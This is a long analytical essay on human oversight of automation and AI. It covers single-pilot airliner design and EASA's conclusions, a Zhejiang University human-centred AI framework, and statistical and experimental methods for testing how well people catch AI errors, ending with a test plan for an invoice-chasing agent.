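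Co-pilots also take time to notice subtle incapacitation, averaging 90 seconds in a 1971 simulation, with a range of 30 seconds to four minutes. Cabin crew checking every 15 minutes would detect a problem after seven and a half minutes on average, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew. Software could watch for illogical inputs, but pilots may make no inputs for long periods in cruise. Cameras can measure how far the eyelids close, though sunglasses and poor light may interfere. A button that the pilot has to press at intervals, like the vigilance device in a train, would show that the pilot was awake but not necessarily thinking clearly.

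A better detector would still leave the question of what the aircraft should do next. Suppose the flight deck can take control when it judges the pilot incapacitated. The four kinds of unsafe control action in STPA would include these:

| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Does not take control when it should | The pilot is confused but still pressing buttons, so the software classifies the pilot as fit |
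| Takes control when it should not | A healthy pilot bends down for a dropped chart while steering around a storm |
| Takes control too late | The pilot faints at 500 feet and the software waits for more evidence |
| Gives control back too soon | The pilot wakes and touches the controls, but is still confused |

Near the ground, even the 90 seconds a co-pilot takes on average would be too long, because an aircraft descending at 700 feet a minute from 500 feet reaches the ground in about 43 seconds. Acting sooner means acting on weaker evidence, so false alarms could easily outnumber real emergencies. If a pilot became fully incapacitated once in a million flight hours, and the software wrongly took control once in 100,000, there would be ten mistaken takeovers for every justified one.

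Designers could let the pilot cancel a takeover, which would protect a healthy pilot from having to struggle against the automation, as pilots did with MCAS on the 737 MAX. But a confused pilot might cancel a takeover that was needed. STPA exposes this conflict early in the design. To settle it, the designers also need to know how often unneeded takeovers and mistaken cancellations would happen, and how much harm each would do.

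Accident records show how much a second pilot has mattered. US data for 1980 to 1989 include 32 incapacitations on charter and similar flights, with 32 deaths, all of them in single-pilot operations. Scheduled airline flights had 51 incapacitations, and the other pilot landed safely every time. This is strong evidence for a second pilot on aircraft that cannot land themselves, but weaker evidence about future airliners, since some small aircraft now have a system that chooses an airport and lands if a passenger presses a button.

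Cross-checking is harder to automate because it covers so many kinds of mistake. In the cruise study's simulator, a pilot dealing alone with a sick passenger initially chose the wrong airport to divert to. The crew corrected the error only after the second pilot returned and they went through the decision together. Software could have rejected a runway that was too short, but it might not have detected a poor reason for preferring one suitable airport to another. Rutten and colleagues found no technical or procedural substitute for cross-checking. Xu suggests that having only one pilot could make decisions more efficient by avoiding conflicts between pilots. The simulator case is a single incident, but it shows the drawback of avoiding those conflicts, because disagreement is one way crews discover mistakes.

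A ground operator could do some of the checking. If every flight had its own operator, the airline would save nothing and communication would become more complicated. An operator who supported several flights would have to catch up quickly with an unfamiliar situation, as Waymo's remote assistants do, and would rely on a link that attackers might jam or fake.

Xu proposes that the pilot should have final control unless incapacitated. If the pilot was incapacitated, the flight deck would find an airport and begin an automatic landing while a ground operator watched. The operator could take over, with final control, if there was enough evidence that a person needed to step in. This makes clear who is in charge in each situation, but somebody or something still has to determine which situation the aircraft is in. If the software classifies the pilot as confused and the pilot disagrees, the rule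 that the pilot has final control does not resolve the disagreement.

Manufacturers already disagree about how far software should limit a healthy pilot. According to Xu, Airbus's software prevents pilots from banking beyond 67 degrees, while Boeing's design lets them exceed its limits in an emergency. Both makers' aircraft crash too rarely for researchers to tell which approach is safer.

Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck conclude that a single-pilot airliner would in practice have to be able to fly itself, because it might need to abandon a take-off, choose an airport and land with nobody at the controls. The pilot would then mostly monitor the aircraft, but would have to be ready to make unforeseen decisions at unpredictable times. That is close to the job Bainbridge thought designers should avoid creating. A designer who only asked which tasks the machine could take over might not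 notice this problem until the cockpit was finished.

### EASA's conclusion and its AI guidance

In June 2025 EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, research could not sufficiently show that one pilot in cruise would be as safe as two. It named five obstacles: detecting incapacitation, fatigue and drowsiness, grogginess after waking (sleep inertia), cross-checking, and physical needs such as going to the toilet. It wants better cockpit technology and more research before anyone explores the idea further. AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) dates the research project to 2021.

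EASA has not shown that flying with fewer pilots is dangerous. Manufacturers did not give the researchers details of their planned systems, so nobody could assess how well those systems would work. The simulator experiments were also small. In one, crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did otherwise. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment did not test the hardest case.

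A sudden loss of cabin pressure would be harder to handle. At 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds in which they can still act usefully, and a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask in that time. Sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, can last up to 35 minutes. The pilot left awake may not be alert either. In the simulator, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

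EASA plans to develop its "Smart Cockpit" for two-pilot flights first. This order is sensible because an incapacitation detector could run for years while a second pilot served as a backup and checked for its mistakes. But such flights would give much less evidence about how pilots behave when they are alone for hours, so good results would not by themselves justify removing one of the two pilots.

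The agency has separate guidance on AI. EASA (2026) describes four levels. At level 0, AI collects and analyses information without direct contact with the user. At level 1 it assists people, at level 2 it makes decisions or acts under human oversight, and at level 3 it works with little or no human intervention in real time. The March 2024 second issue of EASA's concept paper on AI refined the guidance for level 1 and added guidance for level 2. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue for comment until 12 August. It adds level 3, including operations in which the user is somewhere else or absent.

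A single-pilot airliner could be at several of these levels on one flight. Its software would be at level 1 when it suggested an airport, level 2 when it changed course under the pilot's supervision, and level 3 when it landed with the pilot unconscious. The levels therefore work better for classifying each function than the whole aircraft. The US regulator, the FAA, proposes something similar in its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), which has four categories that group requirements for the pilot and the automation by task.

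EASA also suggests questions for regulators to ask, including whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions, since putting somebody in the loop is not enough. The single-pilot research is an example of how to answer this question. The researchers went through a flight one scenario at a time and considered what a lone pilot would have to do in each.

Binding rules are still to come. In November 2025 EASA responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the proposal sets general requirements for any technology instead of amending the rules for each part of aviation. It should last longer as a result, but manufacturers will still have to work out what it means for a particular cockpit.

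### The Zhejiang group's programme

Xu, Gao and their colleagues at Zhejiang University want designers to consider more than the cockpit. Their programme has three levels of analysis. The smallest is the joint cognitive system, which consists of one person and one intelligent machine. Several linked systems form a joint cognitive ecosystem. The largest is the intelligent sociotechnical system, which adds organisations, law and society.

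The widest level updates a theory from the same year as Fitts's list. In 1951 Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth described British coal mines where a mechanised method had broken up small teams that used to do the whole job, which harmed the miners' relationships and their work. They and later researchers argued that designers should plan the technology and the social organisation together. The Zhejiang group thinks the theory needs to change for AI because the machines learn and act on their own. The group's version adds the redesign of human-AI collaboration, joint learning by people and machines, control of AI's risks, and the shifting boundaries of open systems.

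Xu applies these levels to single-pilot flying by widening the analysis in four steps. He starts with the pilot and the flight deck, then adds ground support, then air traffic control, and finally the airlines, manufacturers, certification authorities and public. This can reveal problems that an analysis of one cockpit would miss. For example, a ground operator supporting ten flights can concentrate on one if its pilot falls ill. But if a storm closes an airport, all ten pilots may need help at once, as hundreds of Waymo cars did in the San Francisco blackout. Designers using the framework look for such connections. Working out how many operators the airline needs requires a different method, such as a queueing calculation.

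The group sorts practical methods for human-centred AI into five classes, which differ in how much they help a designer:

| Class | Examples from Gao and colleagues | What a designer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred strategy | Aligning AI with human values, combining human and machine intelligence | Mostly goals, with no test of whether a design meets them |
| Computing and modelling | Explainable AI, human-centred machine learning | Usable techniques, but no rule for choosing between them |
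| Human control | Meaningful human control, keeping a person in the loop | A goal, until another method specifies who controls what and when |
| Interaction design | Interfaces for collaboration, user experience design | Established procedures, such as building prototypes and testing them with users |
| Standards and governance | Ethical standards, rules for data and algorithms | A procedure if the standard includes a test, otherwise a goal |

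The group also has a plan for when a project team should use the methods. It combines the stages of developing an AI system with a common design process, in which designers explore a problem before settling on a solution. A separate maturity model has five stages, from basic awareness of human-centred AI to continuous improvement, with requirements for each. It could help a manager see what a company lacks, but it rates the organisation rather than its products, so a well-organised company could still build a bad cockpit.

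The programme is weakest where designers have to choose between its aims. For single-pilot flying, Gao and colleagues want the design to respect the pilot's mental limits, remain predictable, leave the pilot in final control and share responsibility among the pilot, the flight deck and the ground. These aims are reasonable, but if a confused pilot cancels an automatic landing, leaving the pilot in final control conflicts with respecting the pilot's mental limits. STPA would at least require the team to write down that case and state what a safe design must do.

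Xu and colleagues suggest methods for each level of analysis. They suggest modelling shared awareness, trust and decisions for the person and machine, modelling how linked systems coordinate and pass on knowledge, and redesigning work in organisations. Redesigning work is an established practice with known steps, but models of whole ecosystems are much less developed. Gao and colleagues acknowledge serious gaps in the tools for modelling and testing joint cognitive systems. They also write that their five classes of methods mainly suit fairly closed settings and lack ways to adapt to emergencies, conflicting goals and ethical dilemmas. A single pilot would be most likely to need help in those conditions.

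A design team could still use the programme to decide whom to include in an analysis, and then use more specific methods for the details. For a single-pilot airliner, the widest level would include the airline, the regulator and the ground operators. If the airline wanted one ground operator for every ten flights and the regulator wanted one for every two, the team could not use the framework to decide who was right. It would need evidence of how many emergencies one operator can handle at once.

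## Measuring and testing people together with machines that change

To find out how many emergencies one ground operator can handle, researchers have to watch operators try. They also need a way to judge how well the operators did, and the common measures are all incomplete.

### What the measures miss

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what people know about a situation instead of asking how aware they feel. The experimenter freezes a simulation, hides the displays, asks questions about the situation and marks the answers against the simulator's record. In a simulated approach like that of Asiana flight 214, the experimenter could test perception by asking how fast the plane is flying, understanding by asking whether the autothrottle is controlling the speed, and anticipation by asking what the speed will be in 20 seconds. In *The effect of working memory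 training on situation awareness*, participants in a flight simulator answered 38 questions at six freezes, turning away from the displays to write their answers.

*Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of earlier reviews, cites a meta-analysis in which SAGAT detected the difference researchers expected in 85.5% of 152 studies. The figure was 94% among the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, with enough participants and with answers analysed by question or by level of awareness. The flight simulator study added all the answers into one score, which could hide that a pilot perceives the situation well but fails to anticipate what happens next. The percentages may also misrepresent how well SAGAT works, because they count it as a failure when SAGAT finds no difference where researchers expected one, even if the researchers were wrong.

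Experimenters can't freeze real traffic to test a driver's situation awareness. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* describes an alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method, in which the experimenter asks questions while the work goes on. But a question about the autothrottle may prompt a pilot to check it. *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* adds that such questions may rest on the researcher's own idea of what a driver should be aware of. This problem is harder to avoid with an AI agent, because nobody can write questions in advance about steps the agent hasn't chosen yet. Measuring awareness also can't replace measuring performance, since *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between the two.

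Workload questionnaires such as the NASA Task Load Index ask people to rate things like mental demand, time pressure and effort, usually after the task. A remote assistant who was idle for 55 minutes and overwhelmed for five might rate the hour as moderate, which describes neither period. A low rating could mean that the work was easy or that the person had stopped checking. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, combined body signals with behaviour to estimate workload during the task, which could help identify when the person was overwhelmed.

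Trust questionnaires measure an attitude, so researchers also need to record when people relied on the machine and whether the machine was right. The timing of the questionnaires matters too. In *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Yang and Zhou, 2024), people rated their trust after each simulated drive of about 15 minutes. On one drive, the car requested an unnecessary takeover and later failed to request a necessary one. A single rating at the end of the drive cannot show how much trust fell after each error, or whether it recovered.

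Eye trackers and body sensors collect data continuously without interrupting anyone. In the same experiment, a machine-learning model used eye movements, heart rate, skin conductance and facts about the driver to predict how drivers rated their own awareness every 30 seconds on a four-point scale. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with those ratings, but people judge their own awareness badly. The study also lost 23 of its 67 participants to equipment faults. Gaze is an imperfect guide to attention, as Ford's driver monitor showed in the Philadelphia crash.

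People misjudge their performance as well as their awareness. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) cites a study by the nonprofit METR in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the study is a good reason to time people instead of asking them how long they took.

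Intervention quality is the measure closest to what an employer wants to know. It covers whether people stepped in when the machine was wrong, left it alone when it was right, acted in time and improved the result. Researchers have to record all four, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error but also reject correct work. They also need to measure awareness to explain why people intervened, since a driver may brake for the wrong reason and happen to avoid a lorry. They can measure interventions only if the machine goes wrong during the test.

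### Wizard of Oz studies

In a "Wizard of Oz" study, a hidden person acts as the machine. For example, an office worker types requests to what she thinks is an AI agent, and a researcher in the next room writes the replies. Xu and colleagues recommend the method for trying out intelligent functions early in a project. Before building an agent that makes plans, a team could use it to learn whether workers want to see those plans.

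The method is poor for studying oversight, because the hidden researcher doesn't make a machine's mistakes. A person confused by a credit note would probably hesitate or ask about it, whereas an AI agent might confidently misread it and 200 others. The researcher can make mistakes on purpose, but only ones the team has thought of, and these may be easier to spot than real ones. A worker who catches nine in ten of them might do much worse with the finished product.

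Replaying recorded output from a real AI model, including its mistakes, would remove much of this problem. Since capable models are now easy to obtain, many teams could use a real one from the start and have the hidden person simulate only functions that do not exist yet.

### Why 300 failures are hard to stage

Suppose a company wants to show with 95% confidence that operators miss fewer than 1% of a machine's failures. If they actually missed 1%, they would catch n failures in a row with a probability of 0.99ⁿ. The company needs enough failures to bring that probability below 5%:

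0.99ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

It therefore has to stage 299 failures, and the operators have to catch them all. If they miss even one, the company needs more:

| Claim to support with 95% confidence | Failures needed if operators miss none | Failures needed if they miss one |
|---|---|---|
| Operators miss fewer than 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Fewer than 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Fewer than 1% | 299 | 473 |
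| Fewer than 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,740 |

Good operators can easily fail this test. Operators who miss, on average, only one failure in 200 have a 78% chance of missing at least one in 299.

Bad operators can also go undetected if the company tests too few people. Suppose one operator in 20 misses half of all failures and the rest miss none, for an average of 2.5%. If ten operators face 30 failures each, there is a 60% chance that the group includes no poor operators and so gets a perfect score. Testing 299 people with one failure each would almost certainly reveal the problem.

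The frequency of failures is harder to deal with. If the machine fails once in 1,000 hours of normal work, observing 299 failures would take about 150 working years. Staging a failure every 20 minutes would cut this to 100 hours, but failures would then be 3,000 times as common as at work, and the operators would soon start watching for them. Avetisyan's participants had four takeover events in each drive, and the experimenters had told them that the car might fail to detect an obstacle. Such an experiment can show which signals correlate with awareness, but not how alert a driver is after a month without a failure. A good score under these conditions is best treated as an upper limit on how well people will do at work.

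The company could instead give each person a single unexpected failure after a long uneventful stretch. Anthropic did something close to this when it inserted one dangerous command into each tester's session. But the uneventful stretch in a test lasts hours at most, and no airline could put 299 crews through a full simulator for one failure each.

A small test can expose a bad design, though it takes hundreds of people to show that a design is nearly perfect. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the command, so a few dozen people would have been enough to show that the approval requests gave little protection.

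### How long a result lasts

A test result applies to the version that people used. If the company updates its software every month and repeats the full test each time, it needs about 3,600 people a year who have not seen the test before. If it instead staged 25 failures a month and added them up over the year, the total would describe a mixture of 12 versions. If operators missed 5% of failures on average with one version, there would be a 28% chance that they missed none of the 25 staged that month.

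A new version number is a poor trigger for a retest because many updates leave the person's job unchanged, and a system that learns continuously can change without any release. In *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems*, Yalim and Handley (2025) say that after every significant update, developers should repeat their checks of how people work with an AI system. They acknowledge that deciding which updates are significant takes judgement, and that performance may drift unnoticed between checks.

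A more specific rule would be to retest when the machine makes new kinds of mistake, shows the person different information or can do more without permission, or when the users or their other duties change. The company can look for new mistakes with little effort by running the old and new versions on the same stored cases. If both make the same kinds of mistake equally often, the earlier results with people probably still hold. If the new version makes a different kind, the company can test people on only the cases where those mistakes occur.

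Improvements may call for a retest too, because of the automation conundrum and because the remaining errors may be the most plausible ones.

### Evidence from real work

In field studies, failures happen at their normal rate rather than at one set by an experimenter. Xu and colleagues recommend studying people at home and at work, and following them as the AI changes, but few researchers have done so. In their 2026 review, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how to move from the laboratory to real settings, and that there is too little long-term data to assess systematically whether people lose skills, become dependent on AI or grow less satisfied with their work. This is a serious gap in a programme that has run for nearly ten years, though other groups have it too. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* found 13 reports that met its definition,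 and only two evaluated nurses and AI working together live.

*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) argues that the usual tests of AI models hide how much results vary between users, workflows and settings. Long field studies can reveal that variation, but the software may change during the study. If reviewers catch fewer errors after a year, they may have become careless, or the errors may have become subtler. A company could distinguish these explanations by recording the software version with every result and delaying each update by a month in half its offices. It could then compare people using the old and new versions at the same time.

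Logging near misses is a cheaper method. *NAIL-G*, a framework for nurses' use of AI, suggests counting AI-related incidents and near misses each quarter and measuring how long the hospital takes to deal with them. Staff's descriptions of these events can be valuable because they show how real failures happen, but the count is easy to misread. Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors a quarter, and staff notice 60 and report 30. If their attention slips and they notice only half as many, reports fall to 15, and a manager may conclude that the system has become safer.

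Planted failures solve this problem because the employer knows how many there were. They work where the employer can hold back the result, as with a payment or an email, but nobody can safely plant a failure in a moving robotaxi. They also have to be rare. If a reviewer normally meets one real error a month and the employer plants ten more, the employer is measuring the catch rate in a job with eleven times the usual number of errors.

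Simulated users are the fastest option because an AI model plays the person, so a developer can run thousands of sessions overnight. AIhub's *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026) describes a gap between evaluation and use that they might fill. In the evaluation, doctors wrote each case as a single complete question, and the outcome was the AI's diagnosis. In use, patients described their symptoms over several messages, perhaps vaguely, and the important outcome was whether they could identify their diagnosis afterwards.

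A simulated patient can be vague and ask follow-up questions, which makes the test more realistic. It is much less clear whether it would misunderstand advice as real patients do. Simulating human oversight is harder, since there is no reason to expect an AI model playing a reviewer to get bored by the fiftieth request. If developers program it to become careless, the test will only reproduce the rate of carelessness they chose. Before relying on simulated reviewers, developers should check that these reviewers miss the same errors as real people on the same cases, and repeat the check whenever they update the model that plays the reviewer.

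### Joint activity testing

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) criticises AI evaluation for concentrating on what AI can do alone. Joint activity testing, developed at Ohio State University since 2020, measures people and AI together as the cases get harder. Morey and Rayo write in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that they designed it to help predict how a team will respond to untested situations. A team whose performance declines gradually may cope with a somewhat harder case, but if performance collapses at some point, the designers need to know where that point is.

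In the largest of these studies, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. They worked with no AI, an AI estimate of the chance of an emergency, AI notes on the relevant data, or both the estimate and the notes. A good reviewer would be more concerned about patients who later had an emergency than about those who did not.

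When the AI's estimates were most accurate, participants distinguished the two groups 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the estimates were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse, even though they had handled some of these cases easily without AI. A fall of 100% on this measure means that participants could no longer tell the groups apart, and a larger fall means that they worried more about the wrong patients. Adding notes to the estimate made little difference, even when the notes did not support it. Michael Rayo, one of the researchers, says in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the estimate "swept everything else away".

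An average would have hidden this, because if the AI improved performance by 60% in nine cases and worsened it by 110% in the tenth, the average would still be a gain of 43%. The researchers therefore want results reported separately for cases where the AI does well, badly and in between. The National Academies similarly call for tests in abnormal situations that may be beyond the AI's limits.

The study is strong evidence that a misleading estimate can override a reviewer's judgement, and it is unusually large for the laboratory, whose earlier projects mostly had 20 to 30 participants. But most participants were students, and they judged records rather than patients they could examine. With only ten cases, they also had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong.

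Some cases were easy for nurses but hard for the AI, so a single scale from easy to hard would not have shown where the danger was. Testers have to vary difficulty for people and difficulty for the AI, and after an update different cases may be hard for the AI. The researchers warn that fixing each failure a test reveals can create new ones, so they want tests to measure how well people recover from failures they did not expect. They admit that the method is slow and expensive and takes expertise. The work is still promising but not yet definitive, as *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) described it.

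### Human readiness levels

A company also has to decide when it has tested enough. The US standard ANSI/HFES 400, approved in September 2021, provides a scale from 1 to 9 for rating how ready a technology is for people to use, matching the technology readiness levels engineers already use. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2022) gives the example of an Army system whose developers had done incomplete task analyses and not considered what its users could physically and mentally manage.

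HFES's *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021), a draft of the standard, describes the levels. At levels 1 to 3, specialists study the people and the work and set requirements. At levels 4 to 6 they test prototypes, using people from outside the design team by level 5. Level 6 requires realistic simulations, including emergencies, with representative users. At levels 7 and 8 they test the final system in its working environment, and at level 9 people use it while specialists keep monitoring their performance. If the technology has reached level 6 and human readiness is one level behind, the draft rates the risk to the project as high.

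The scale makes it harder for a manager to put off considering users until the end, but a rating is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Handley (2025) points out in *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)* that the standard doesn't specify how to produce the data for a rating. One company could claim level 6 after testing 12 people and another after testing 300.

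The scale also suits products whose design stops changing. The draft treats the engineering design as essentially fixed by level 7, but an AI system may get a new model every month after that. Yalim and Handley therefore want ratings to expire as the system and its users change, and they add requirements for the AI model at each level. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured whether using the scale reduces errors or saves money.

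One practical rule would be to lower the rating to the last level whose evidence is still valid. After changing the wording on a screen, the company might need to repeat only the final tests. If an update let an agent send emails without approval, the company would have to go back to level 3, because the person's job would have changed.

### A minimum test plan for an invoice agent

Suppose a company has 40 office workers who will use an AI agent to chase unpaid invoices. Each worker checks about 500 invoices a month, the agent gets about one in 500 wrong, and its software changes monthly. After an analysis of the work has identified the most harmful mistakes, the company would need at least these tests:

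| When | Test | Reason to act |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 60 people who have not seen the test each do a normal batch containing one real, unannounced agent error, then a set of cases from easy to hard | Many people miss the first error, or do worse with the agent than without it on any kind of case |
| Every month | The company plants one error per worker and stops the affected reminder from reaching the customer | The catch rate falls below a limit set in advance |
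| At every update | The old and new versions process the same 500 stored cases, including the hardest ones known | The agent makes a new kind of mistake, errs much more or less often, or gains new powers |
| Every six months | Some workers do a batch without the agent | They do worse than they did before launch |

Before launch, the testers should test people with errors the real agent has made. They should record how many errors people catch, how many correct entries they wrongly change and how long they take. Just after each person approves the first list, the testers can hide the screen and ask which customers will get a reminder and why. For comparison, another 30 people should do the same work without the agent.

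If all 60 catch the first error, the company can be 95% confident that people like them miss fewer than 5% of such errors under test conditions. If 24 miss it, the true miss rate is probably between 29% and 53%, and the company should redesign the review before relying on it.

The monthly test doubles the number of errors each worker encounters, from about one to two, which is a tolerable distortion. Workers should know that the company plants errors, but not when. One planted error a month is too few to judge an individual, so managers should look only at the total for all staff. If the staff normally catch 80%, the company could investigate whenever they catch 27 or fewer of the 40 planted errors. Chance alone would cause this in about one month in 23. If the true catch rate fell to 60%, the company would have an 87% chance of noticing in the first month. After a low result, and until the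 company finds the cause, a second person should check every reminder before it goes out.
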